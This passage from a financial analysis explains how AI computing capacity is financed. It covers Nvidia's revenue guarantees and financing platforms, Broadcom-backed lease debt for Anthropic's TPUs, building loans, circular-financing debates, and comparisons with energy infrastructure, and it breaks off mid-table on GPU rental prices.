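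Firmus would also need about $2.9 billion of its own money if 170,000 GPUs cost $70,000 each, or $11.9 billion in total, and banks lent 76 percent of that. This is more than half of what the company was worth in April, and the newer chips planned for the site may cost more than $70,000 each. Firmus does have experience with large loans, having financed a cluster of 18,000 GB300s in Melbourne through a $10 billion facility led by the investment firm Blackstone.

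The Batam campus should go live in the first quarter of 2027, according to Quartz (2026). It will have no capacity for Nvidia to buy until it goes live.

### CoreWeave and AMD

Nvidia had already made a similar promise to CoreWeave, which disclosed a $6.3 billion agreement in September 2025. Under it, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, through April 2032. The sum is larger than SharonAI's guarantee but matters much less to CoreWeave, because it equals less than 5 percent of the $132.5 billion in contracted revenue that the company reported a year later. CoreWeave could already borrow against its large customers' contracts, whereas SharonAI and Firmus are using Nvidia's promise to finance clusters for customers whose contracts a bank wouldn't accept.

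AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, started even earlier. By June 2025 it was offering to rent back capacity from cloud companies that agreed to buy more of its chips. If they couldn't sell all the capacity, AMD would rent a large part of it on long contracts and use it to develop its own software. AMD made the offer to neoclouds such as Crusoe and TensorWave, but also to Amazon and Oracle, which didn't need help buying GPUs. The offer probably appealed to those two mainly because it made AMD's chips less risky to try. Nvidia didn't have to persuade anyone to try its chips in mid-2026, but it did need buyers who could borrow to pay for them.

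AMD's programmers can use only so many GPUs, which limits its offer. Nvidia has a similar problem on a larger scale. It needs computing for its own research, but Nishball and colleagues write that it does not want to use the capacity it has guaranteed, so it would have to resell most of what it bought.

### Why Nvidia offers the guarantees

Nvidia's most immediate reason for offering the guarantees is to sell more GPUs. It would receive about $2.1 billion from a 40,000-GPU cluster that costs $2.8 billion, assuming, as Lee and Greenbaum do, that it gets 75 percent of spending on computing equipment. If SharonAI's rents followed the path in SemiAnalysis's example, Nvidia's 18 percent would add $1.6 billion over six years. Nvidia calls this income a "recurring, usage-linked earnings stream".

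Nvidia could instead have attracted weaker buyers by cutting its prices, but a price cut costs money on every chip, while a guarantee costs money only if rents fall below the floor. That cost could be large. If SharonAI's GPUs rented for an average of about $1.16 an hour, half the floor price, and Nvidia had to buy and resell all of the capacity, it would lose about $2.4 billion, more than it earned from selling the chips. Nvidia could afford one such loss, as it had about $80.5 billion of cash and short-term investments in April 2026. But it has since made much larger promises, including a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus that OpenAI plans in Ohio, as Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

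Nvidia also wants to depend less on the hyperscalers, since it loses sales when they move work to chips they designed themselves. If more computing runs in neoclouds, Nvidia has more customers and each has less bargaining power. Nishball and colleagues think this matters more to Nvidia than its share of the rent. Hyperscalers can back only so many loans, so Nvidia's sales will eventually depend on lenders learning to finance other companies.

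The guarantees are supposed to give lenders time to learn how neoclouds perform. A bank that finances a guaranteed cluster can watch for six years how a neocloud finds customers, what they pay and how quickly rents fall. SemiAnalysis hopes that banks will then lend to neoclouds without a guarantee, as they do to memory-chip makers, whose prices also swing. Nvidia has also started guaranteeing leases on data center space, because a neocloud with GPUs and a loan may still fail to persuade a landlord to rent to it.

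The program's stated aim is to help companies that want GPUs for a short time. Nvidia names Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run AI models for other businesses, as examples of the companies it hopes to serve. Nishball and colleagues expect the guaranteed clusters to offer them rentals of a year or less, which few neoclouds still offered in mid-2026.

There is little evidence of this yet. The customer contracts SharonAI has announced since June are five-year take-or-pay deals with large technology companies and an AI lab, which lenders would finance even without a guarantee. These deals appear to be separate from the guaranteed cluster, which may still go to smaller customers. But a neocloud with a guarantee is free to choose its customers, and its lenders will prefer those that sign for five years.

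In mid-2026, neoclouds had enough customers but too little credit, and some start-ups were prepaying for whole clusters. A guarantee that helps a neocloud serve those customers meets existing demand. Critics of supplier financing worry that Nvidia creates artificial demand by helping its customers pay for its chips. A guarantee would be much harder to defend against that criticism if the cluster opened after rents had fallen, and most of Firmus's chips won't arrive until 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis knew of many more guarantees that the companies had not made public by July 2026, so SharonAI and Firmus may not be typical.

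## Anthropic's chips: a lease supported by Broadcom

Other chip suppliers use their credit to help customers borrow. In June 2026, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. TPUs are AI processors that Google develops with the chip designer Broadcom, which agreed to cover most of the investors' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led the deal, called it the largest private financing ever.

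### The lease and the three tranches

A special-purpose vehicle borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. According to Quartz (2026), Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit set up the vehicle, and other investors took about half of the debt. Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Apollo holds the vehicle's equity, which press reports put at about $0.8 billion. On that figure, debt makes up nearly 98 percent of the vehicle's funding.

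The vehicle draws the loans in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects it to have drawn about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. With this staging, lenders should never have much money at risk without racks to secure it.

Anthropic's rent pays the interest and principal. If the rent repays the whole debt in equal yearly payments, it comes to about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, about $9 billion, but only 17 percent of its annualized revenue by May 2026, $47 billion. Broadcom warned in an April filing that Anthropic's use of its TPU capacity depends on the lab's "continued commercial success".

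The debt has three tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A1 and A2 are senior debt and B is junior debt. While Anthropic pays its rent, investors in all three receive what the vehicle owes them. If there isn't enough money for everyone, B investors would be the first lenders to lose money, so they charge more interest.

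### If Anthropic stops paying

The vehicle has no other customers, so if the rent stops, it can't pay its lenders. Broadcom can then either take over the lease and find another use for the chips, or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed. B investors get only what is left of the proceeds.

Suppose the vehicle has drawn all of the debt and Anthropic defaults after two years of equal payments. The vehicle then owes about $19.0 billion on A1 and A2 and $2.9 billion on B. Suppose also that the racks, which cost about $35 billion, sell for $10 billion.

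| | Owed or invested | From the sale | From Broadcom | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 investors | $19.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $0 |
| B investors | $2.9 billion | $0 | $0 | $2.9 billion |
| Apollo's equity | $0.8 billion | $0 | $0 | $0.8 billion |

Because B is so thin, what its investors get depends on a small difference in the sale price. They recover everything if the racks sell for at least $21.9 billion (62 percent of their original cost) and nothing if the racks sell for less than $19.0 billion (54 percent).

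None of the companies' filings gives a resale value for the racks. TPUs probably have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's GPUs, since most AI companies have written their software for Nvidia's chips. Google is an obvious buyer, but it might not need them in a downturn. Chicago Booth's Stefan Hepp warns that if several labs defaulted at the same time, so many used chips would go on sale that prices would fall.

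Hepp describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on chips, so A1 and A2 investors mainly need to judge whether Broadcom could pay. In its June quarterly report, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. That is a little over eight months of operating cash flow at the pace of the quarter to May 3, when it generated about $10.5 billion. Broadcom could probably afford this, though a slump in AI spending would also hurt its chip sales just as the guarantee came due.

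The $29 billion is slightly less than the $30 billion of A1 and A2 notes, though Quartz reports that Broadcom must cover the full balance of both tranches. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic starts paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive, so the senior balance may never reach $30 billion. The $29 billion is the amount before subtracting what Broadcom would recover by selling or reusing the racks.

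Unlike Nvidia's revenue guarantees, which help a neocloud keep paying its loan, Broadcom's promise takes effect only after its customer has defaulted.

### What Broadcom's support is worth

A2 investors accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B investors do. But Broadcom's support is only one of A2's two advantages over B. A2 investors also have an earlier claim on the rent and the racks.

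If investors would have accepted 7.25 percent on A2 without Broadcom's support, that support would explain 1.5 points of the 2.75-point gap, and A2's right to be repaid first would explain the other 1.25. The support could explain the whole gap only if being repaid first were worth nothing, so Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on what the support is worth to investors. On $24 billion, 2.75 points is $660 million a year.

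The bound is less reliable for the deal as a whole. Investors bought only $4.5 billion of unsupported notes. To sell $34.5 billion of them, the vehicle might have had to pay much more than 8.5 percent, and it might not have found enough buyers at any reasonable rate. B investors may also benefit somewhat from Broadcom, because the rent would continue if Broadcom took over the lease. Both effects suggest that the support saved more than the gap implies.

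The gap also gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. If A2 investors expected to lose nothing in a default and B investors expected to lose everything, the extra 2.75 points would imply a default risk of 2.75 percent a year, or about 13 percent over five years. Investors' estimate is probably lower, because part of the gap compensates them for holding B notes, which, like CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan, are harder to sell.

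### Loans for the buildings

The racks also need buildings. Fluidstack, which provides data center capacity and operating services to Anthropic, is leasing five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The project companies that own them have borrowed about $15.2 billion. Epoch AI gives the debt for each site, and the last column divides it by the site's capacity:

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
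|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
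| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply a building cost of about $13.2 million per megawatt of computing equipment. At that price, debt would pay for about 80 percent of the five projects together, but for essentially all of River Bend and Meridian Arc. Those two may cost more to build, or their owners may have put in very little of their own money.

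Google supports this debt much as Broadcom supports the debt on the chips. The terms vary by site. At Lake Mariner, according to Epoch AI, TeraWulf has to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack pays rent on each one from the day TeraWulf delivers it. The lease initially runs for ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. It also benefits because it sells TPU hardware and owns roughly 14 percent of Anthropic.

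Google's support for each Lake Mariner building starts only when that building's lease starts. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish the work. This may be why the Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent, 2 percentage points more than the A2 notes. Lake Mariner has no comparable tranche without Google's support, so nobody can calculate how much the support reduced the rate.

The building leases also last twice as long as the chip lease. Even if Anthropic makes every payment on its racks, Fluidstack will owe about five more years of rent at Lake Mariner when the chip lease ends. Someone will then have to keep using the old TPUs or finance new ones.

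### Later deals and Broadcom's exposure

The chip deal was the first on the AI XPV Platform, which Broadcom set up with Apollo and Blackstone (Broadcom, 2026). The three companies want the platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) had already agreed in April to take multiple gigawatts of newer TPUs from 2027, so it was likely to need more financing soon.

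By August, Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise over $60 billion (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). The $63 billion deal that followed in October had a different lineup, with Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranging the senior debt and Blackstone committing money for the junior debt. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) mentions neither Apollo nor the platform. The deal uses a new vehicle but a very similar structure, in which Anthropic leases the chips and Broadcom supports only the senior debt.

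Some of the banks considered withdrawing from the deal because they thought the pay was too low for the risk, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg coverage. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, kept them in by agreeing to higher interest rates and stronger protection against losses. The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of bonds as early as the first quarter of 2027, which would halve their exposure. If interest rates rise sharply before then, they may have to sell the bonds at a loss, because they have agreed to cap the rate on the loan.

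Estimates of the October senior debt range from about $42 billion, in 董's report, to the Reuters figure of $43.5 billion that 황 (2026), in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, cites. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must make up any gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding lease amount and the value of the racks. With $40 billion outstanding and racks worth $20 billion, for example, it would pay $9 billion:

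Broadcom's payment = 0.725 × 40 − 20 = $9 billion

Adding the June maximum brings the total to about $71 billion to $73 billion, though the two guarantees will probably peak at different times. According to 许, Bank of America estimates that Broadcom's exposure would peak at about $370 billion in mid-2029 if the platform reached 20 gigawatts.

Multiplying the first deal's $29 billion by 20 gives $580 billion. The bank's estimate of $370 billion is probably lower because labs would have paid off much of the early leases before the last racks arrived, and because the first deal covers more than one gigawatt. The estimate equals almost nine years of Broadcom's cash flow at its early 2026 pace. That comparison somewhat overstates the burden, since Broadcom expects its annual revenue from AI chips to reach $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Broadcom would also lose the full amount only if all of the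 labs defaulted at the peak and their racks were worthless. But Moody's has already warned, according to 황, that taking on several large financings in a short time could increase Broadcom's financial risk.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, describes a facility that could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year TPU lease. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can use the notes only to pay lease fees, not to raise cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the principal every quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years if Anthropic neither repaid it nor converted it into shares.

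These notes could help Anthropic through a temporary shortage of cash. They would be much less useful in a serious crisis. Anthropic warns that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and limit its use of the notes. The notes also increase what Broadcom could lose if Anthropic failed, beyond its guarantees and lost chip sales.

### Does financing limit AI growth?

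Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The chip and building loans together total almost exactly $50 billion. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models. It expects later deals to be larger and cheaper once lenders have seen labs make their payments on the first ones. A month earlier, Nishball and colleagues had ranked financing among the main obstacles to the buildout.

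The two analyses partly concern different borrowers. Epoch AI studied Anthropic, a lab with fast-growing revenue and two rich suppliers that want it to buy more chips. Nishball and colleagues worry most about neoclouds whose customers are start-ups and other companies that can't sign five-year contracts. Both can be right if lenders compete for Anthropic's debt and turn those neoclouds away.

While banks were arranging $63 billion for Anthropic's chips, Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data center run by Lambda, a much smaller AI computing company. According to 董, the bank had roughly doubled the yield and still found few buyers. This shows that lenders' enthusiasm for Anthropic doesn't extend to everyone, though one difficult bond sale doesn't prove that all neoclouds face the same problem.

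The Anthropic deals also fit Nishball and colleagues' claim that lenders want a strong company's promise. Broadcom supports 87 percent of the June chip debt, and Google supports the rent on the buildings. The main difference is that the promise came from suppliers, not from a hyperscaler renting the computers. Epoch AI's conclusion also depends on such support, because Epoch expects lenders to finance labs at least when established companies share the risk.

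The two views still conflict over how much lenders will provide to the labs themselves. Epoch AI considers Anthropic a good test because lenders arranged much of the financing before the company's revenue jumped. But the chip loans, more than two-thirds of the money, closed in June, after annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. Some of the terms may have been set earlier, since Broadcom was already discussing financing with partners in April. The building loans are still better evidence that investors will lend well ahead of a lab's revenue, though Google supports those loans.

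The October deal gives both sides some support. About $18 billion of it is junior debt without Broadcom's guarantee, four times as much as in June, which suggests that investors had become more willing to rely on Anthropic and its chips. But Blackstone, the only lender to commit to any of this debt in advance, provided only half, so the rest apparently still needed buyers. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Apollo had not finished selling the June debt to other investors, which Apollo denies.

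On this evidence, financing problems had not stopped Anthropic from getting chips by late 2026, but its deals were becoming harder to arrange. Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the near term, while SemiAnalysis's forecast runs to 2029. The June chip loans, the five building loans and the October deal total about $113 billion, less than 2 percent of the $7.1 trillion in the forecast.

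## Nvidia's $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding, which are statements of intent, with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The six firms would set up platforms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, but the partnerships still depended on final agreements (NVIDIA, 2026). The plan was much larger than the chip-financing platform that Broadcom and its partners announced in June, but it was at a much earlier stage. Broadcom and its partners already had about $35 billion when they announced their platform.

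### What the $500 billion is

The $500 billion is outside money that the platforms are meant to raise over time and spend on computing capacity for AI labs, neoclouds and other businesses. In a follow-up post, Nvidia said the money is not a single fund, a commitment to one customer or revenue for Nvidia. It equals about 7 percent of the $7.1 trillion in SemiAnalysis's debt forecast. If the platforms spent all of it on campuses at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, and Nvidia received 75 percent of the spending on computing equipment, Nvidia's resulting sales would be about $256 billion.

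The $500 billion figure has no timetable. 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), a Chinese report that relies partly on unnamed insiders, describes it as a mix of deals already under discussion and a forecast of near-term demand. Goldman Sachs, Blackstone and Apollo had worked for months on ways to lend to Nvidia's customers but had made little progress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then decided to publicize the effort, and Nvidia told the three firms only days before the announcement that KKR, BlackRock and Brookfield would join.

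Huang says in Gillespie (2026) that he approached only six firms and none turned him down. The two accounts are compatible, since a firm gives up little by signing a memorandum that lets it reject every deal. One person involved told reporters that Huang wanted a "debt shop window" to show customers and nervous investors that money was available.

### From single deals to a platform

CoreWeave's GPU loans differ in their customers, interest rates and guarantees, so a lender has to study each one mostly from scratch. A platform would let its manager reuse much of that work. If several sites use the same Nvidia racks, an engineer's report on one site mostly applies to the next. If customers sign nearly identical leases, lawyers and rating agencies can focus on the differences. Nvidia calls the platforms "repeatable", but its announcement includes no standard lease or loan agreement.

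As in Anthropic's chip deal, special-purpose vehicles would borrow the money and lease the chips to AI companies. In *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, Roytburg (2026) expects Apollo, KKR and the other managers to place most of this debt with insurers and pension funds. 金融界 reports that private credit would provide most of the money, but the vehicles would also have to sell bonds publicly, some worth tens of billions of dollars. Executives from the six firms said in a television interview that some of the money might come from individual investors.

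A platform can also pool many customers. Suppose each customer has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and a default costs the lender half the loan. A lender with one customer has a 10 percent chance of losing half its money. If it divides the same money equally among 20 customers, it still expects to lose 5 percent, but it has only about a 4 percent chance of losing more than 10 percent, as long as the defaults are independent.

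The benefit of pooling disappears if all 20 customers fail together. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to* (2026) raises this objection, because the projects in a pool may depend on the same few AI labs, the same chips and the same demand forecasts. An investor with a share of 50 data centers could still lose money on all of them at once.

BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, compared the plan to the beginnings of mortgage-backed securities in the 1970s. But SiliconANGLE points out that nobody has yet proposed pooling the loans, dividing them into tranches and selling them widely. It expects that to happen only if the platforms first build a record of repaid loans.

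### Nvidia's support for resale values

Nvidia says it may provide residual value support for "up to 25% of an opportunity", deciding project by project. If the chips are worth less than expected when the financing ends, Nvidia would make up part of the gap. Meta made a similar promise to Hyperion's bondholders, but Meta is the tenant and can avoid paying by continuing to lease the site, whereas Nvidia would be supporting equipment that other companies use.

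The guarantees for SharonAI and Firmus protect rental income instead. A single fall in chip prices can trigger both kinds of promise, but at different times. Take the $70,000 GB300 from the earlier example, whose floor price drops to $2.46 an hour in the third year. Suppose a better chip arrives at the start of that year, and GB300 rents fall to 20 percent below the floor and stay there.

With a revenue guarantee, Nvidia buys the capacity at the floor price and loses 20 percent when it resells it.

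With residual value support, a vehicle owns the GPU and leases it to an AI lab for four years at a fixed rent. The rent repays all of the loan except $20,000, which the lenders expect to recover by selling the GPU. The lab keeps paying the same rent after the new chip arrives, so Nvidia pays nothing at first. When the lease ends, the GPU can earn only about $7,000 above its running costs over the following two years. If it sells for $6,000, the lenders are $14,000 short.

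| Year | Nvidia's loss on the revenue guarantee | Nvidia's payment under residual value support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $4,300 | $0 |
| 4 | $3,500 | $14,000, when the lease ends |
| 5 | $2,900 | – |
| 6 | $2,400 | – |
| Total | $13,100 | $14,000 |

The totals are close only because of the prices in this example. The more important difference for a lender arises if the lab renting the chips goes bankrupt in the third year. Under the revenue guarantee, Nvidia replaces the lab as the customer and the loan payments continue. Support that pays only when the financing ends does not replace the missing rent, so lenders must rely on the lab to pay for the full four years. Nvidia also takes a share of high rents under its revenue guarantees, but it has announced no such share for the platforms. Some deals will probably include one, since the August release promises "long-duration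 usage-linked revenue".

The table assumes that the 25 percent refers to the GPU's original cost, so Nvidia could pay up to $17,500. Nvidia's statement isn't that precise. If Nvidia instead covered a quarter of the shortfall, it would pay $3,500 and the lenders would lose $10,500. The lenders would need to settle which definition applies before deciding how much to lend.

Many reports conclude that Nvidia could owe $125 billion, which is 25 percent of $500 billion. That is a little less than two quarters of profit at its current pace, based on net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia's true exposure should be well below that, because it offers the support only "in some cases" and would owe the full amount only if the chips lost a lot of value in all of them.

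Nvidia's shares fell 2.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The yearly cost of insuring its debt against default rose as high as 0.77 percent of the amount insured and has almost doubled since late May. According to 金融界, bond investors worried that Nvidia was taking on much more risk, but calmed down somewhat after Huang explained the 25 percent limit.

### Is it circular financing?

In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customers' purchases, so part of its sales revenue is its own money coming back. Nvidia has faced accusations of this because it owns shares in many of the companies that buy its chips. Tunguz (2026) puts these stakes in AI start-ups and neoclouds at $101 billion. Nvidia also lets customers pay later. They took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter that ended in July, up from 45. At $96 billion of revenue a quarter, the extra 15 days amount to about $16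 billion of credit.

Two weeks before the August announcement, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described reported talks on that guarantee and on another $350 billion of chip financing. Critics called the arrangement circular.

Nvidia says the new platforms address this concern because outside investors provide the money and decide independently whether each customer can pay. *AI's future runs through credit desks* (Gul, 2026) goes further and calls the plan the opposite of circular financing. Morgan Stanley's Joseph Moore and Bank of America's Vivek Arya were also broadly reassured because Nvidia would put up only a small part of the capital.

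The reply is worth taking seriously. Apollo and Blackstone also finance Google's TPUs through Broadcom's platform, so they can lend against a rival's chips if Nvidia's customers look weak. Apollo and KKR own insurance businesses that may end up holding some of the debt, which gives them a reason to avoid bad loans.

Some of the six firms, however, already have ties to Nvidia. BlackRock works with it in a group called the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Nvidia is also a founding investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure, which KKR's chief executives mention as part of their partnership. The six firms stand to earn fees for arranging deals and managing the money, while the insurers, pension funds and savers who supply it would bear most of any losses.

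Nvidia's reply also leaves open what the investors would decide without its support. Suppose a vehicle spends $100 on computing equipment, of which Nvidia receives $75:

gross profit = 0.75 × 75 ≈ $56

profit after paying the maximum support = 56 − 25 = $31

This calculation uses Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, which doesn't deduct research and other overheads. Nvidia could therefore profit from a deal even if the lenders lose money. It has less reason than they do to turn away a risky customer, so the main safeguard is the lenders' willingness to refuse. Nvidia's support weakens that safeguard because it covers some of the lenders' potential losses, which gives them less reason to refuse.

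In Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, Ben Thompson calls the support "in a certain sense, a price cut". If Nvidia expects a 10 percent chance of having to pay $20 on the $100 deal, its promise costs $2 on average, or less than 3 percent of what it receives for the chips. A customer that can't borrow without the promise would gain far more from it than from a 3 percent discount. Thompson thinks Nvidia needs to offer something like this because Google and Amazon sell competing chips that are probably cheaper.

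Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere, asks why a company confident in demand for its chips would need to guarantee their resale value. Nvidia points to the strong rents that its older chips still earn. SiliconANGLE interprets the guarantee more moderately, as a sign that lenders do not yet accept Nvidia's view of resale values without extra protection. Lenders might reasonably want that protection for any new kind of collateral, even if it later proved sound.

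Outside financing also doesn't guarantee that customers are paying with their own money. A start-up could lease GPUs from an independent financing vehicle and pay the rent out of an investment from Nvidia. Even though the lender made its own decision to finance the GPUs, Nvidia would still be funding part of its own sales.

The charge fits the platforms less well than it fits Nvidia's investments in its customers, because others would provide most of the money and take most of the risk. It still partly applies to any deal that lenders would have rejected without Nvidia's support. The best test would be to compare similar loans with and without that support, as Epoch AI did with the tranches of Anthropic's chip debt. If lenders began to make the unsupported loans at only slightly higher rates, Nvidia would have a much stronger case against the charge.

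### The platforms by December 2026

The six partners had not signed any individual deals when Nvidia made its announcement, according to 金融界's sources. Memorandums do not always lead to contracts. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, and a year later 金融界 still described the plan as an unfulfilled memorandum. JPMorgan was nevertheless discussing how to join the platforms, and Morgan Stanley announced its own $1.5 trillion framework for American innovation and national security, with AI at the top of its list.

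Nvidia signed its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus in August, but that project is separate from the financing platforms. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, on the company's support for the land, power and buildings, which the developer SB Energy will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. The guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts, and with limited exceptions the buildings can house only Nvidia's equipment. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that the guarantee protects the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. It is capped at $105 billion, compared with the $125 billion Nvidia could owe if it supported every platform deal in full. The 25 percent limit on platform deals is therefore a poor measure of Nvidia's overall risk.

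The Ohio project also makes up most of Nvidia's disclosed guarantees. As of October 25, Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under all of them and had paid nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Guarantees for everything except Ohio total $13 billion. By July, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data center leases. If those guarantees had not changed and the $118 billion includes any support for the platforms, that support was at most $9.5 billion. At 25 percent per deal, that would be enough for $38 billion of deals, or less than 8 percent of the $500 billion. The platforms could have financed more deals without Nvidia's support, which this total would not include.

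The plan has also lost its main promoter, Huang, who resigned in November after what Nvidia's board called personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Kress became interim chief executive. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports her assurance that Nvidia's commitment to its customers and partners would not change. In August, she had defended Nvidia's investments in its partners, telling investors that "our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026).

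Nvidia's need for customers who can borrow is still growing. In November it raised its revenue growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70 percent to about 75 percent, and Kress expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of its business.

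## Compute compared with energy infrastructure

Nvidia's financing platforms depend on insurers and pension funds treating compute as infrastructure, as they already treat power plants and pipelines. If these investors trusted income from GPU rentals as they trust income from electricity sales, neoclouds would need fewer guarantees from chip makers and hyperscalers.

### The argument for a new asset class

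BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, said at the Milken Institute conference in May 2026 that compute, chips, memory and electricity were all in short supply, and he predicted a market in "futures on compute". Duprey, in *BlackRock’s Larry Fink Says AI Is Creating a New Trillion Dollar Asset*, compares this with airlines' use of oil futures to fix the price of fuel months ahead. An AI company could fix its GPU rent in the same way. A week later, CME Group, which runs the main American oil futures market, announced a plan for such contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *CME to Create Futures Market for Computing Power Backing AI* (2026).

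Nvidia argued in August that its systems earn revenue, serve many kinds of customer and can pass to a new customer when needs change. It added that improvements to CUDA, its software for programming its GPUs, let a chip do more work as it ages. Few other infrastructure assets improve after installation.

Nishball and colleagues expect banks to learn to lend to neoclouds without a guarantee. They compare neoclouds with petrochemical companies and memory-chip makers, which build factories that take years to pay off but sell products whose prices can change within weeks. Banks lend to these manufacturers anyway because they understand the business and can judge how much debt it can bear.

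This is probably the strongest version of the argument, because it doesn't require a GPU to last for decades or earn a steady income. Lenders only need to get their money back before the chips lose their value, and to have a reasonable idea of what the chips will earn until then. They can also lend before a futures market exists, as they did to oil companies for many decades before the main American crude oil futures contract began trading in 1983.

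### What made energy easy to finance

In the 1980s and 1990s, an independent power plant usually had a power purchase agreement, in which a utility promised to buy the plant's electricity for 15 to 25 years. The utility could generally pass the cost on to homes and businesses, which made it a dependable buyer. A lender could therefore predict most of the plant's income before construction began.

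Oil producers rarely have a buyer committed for 20 years, but they can sell a standard grade of crude to many refineries at close to a public benchmark price, such as Brent. Banks estimate how much oil a field will produce, apply a cautious price and lend a fraction of the estimated value. They usually repeat the calculation twice a year and reduce the loan if prices or reserves have fallen. The producer can also sell futures, which fix a price now for oil it will produce later.

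A gas-fired plant can run for 30 years or more, so its owner may recover from several years of low electricity prices.

| | Power plants and oil fields | Compute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contracts | Often 15 to 25 years for power | About five years for large customers, a year or less for many others |
| Price benchmarks | Public and widely accepted | Several competing indices, with most deals private |
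| Futures | Large, established markets | American exchanges still seeking approval in the autumn |
| Output | Standard grades of oil, and electricity on a shared grid | Varies by chip, network, location and contract |
| Useful life | Often decades | Five to six years in company accounts, sometimes longer in practice |

### Long contracts

Compute compares most favorably with energy infrastructure on the share of an asset's life that contracts cover. A five-year take-or-pay contract covers most of the period over which companies depreciate their servers, while a 20-year power contract covers about two-thirds of a 30-year plant's life. By this measure, a lender to CoreWeave whose loan is backed by a Meta contract has at least as much protection as a traditional power plant lender.

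Buyers of compute are less dependable than buyers of power, though. People keep using electricity in a recession, and regulators usually let a utility recover what it pays for power. An AI lab has no similar right to recover what it pays for compute, and its revenue depends on staying ahead of its competitors. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's note for investors, also warns that a long contract does not make up for weak termination rights or a lack of money to replace the hardware.

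Start-ups and companies that run AI models for others won't sign five-year contracts. A lender financing GPUs for them therefore has to rely on the other factors in the table, starting with how long the chips can be rented out at a useful rate.

### What GPUs rent for

Nvidia has good evidence that older chips keep earning. It introduced the A100 in 2020, and customers still rent it and sign multi-year deals for it. Rents for the H100, its successor, have risen:

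| Chip and type of price | Date | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | October 2025 | About $1.70 |
| H100, one-year contracts | March 2026 | About $2.35 |
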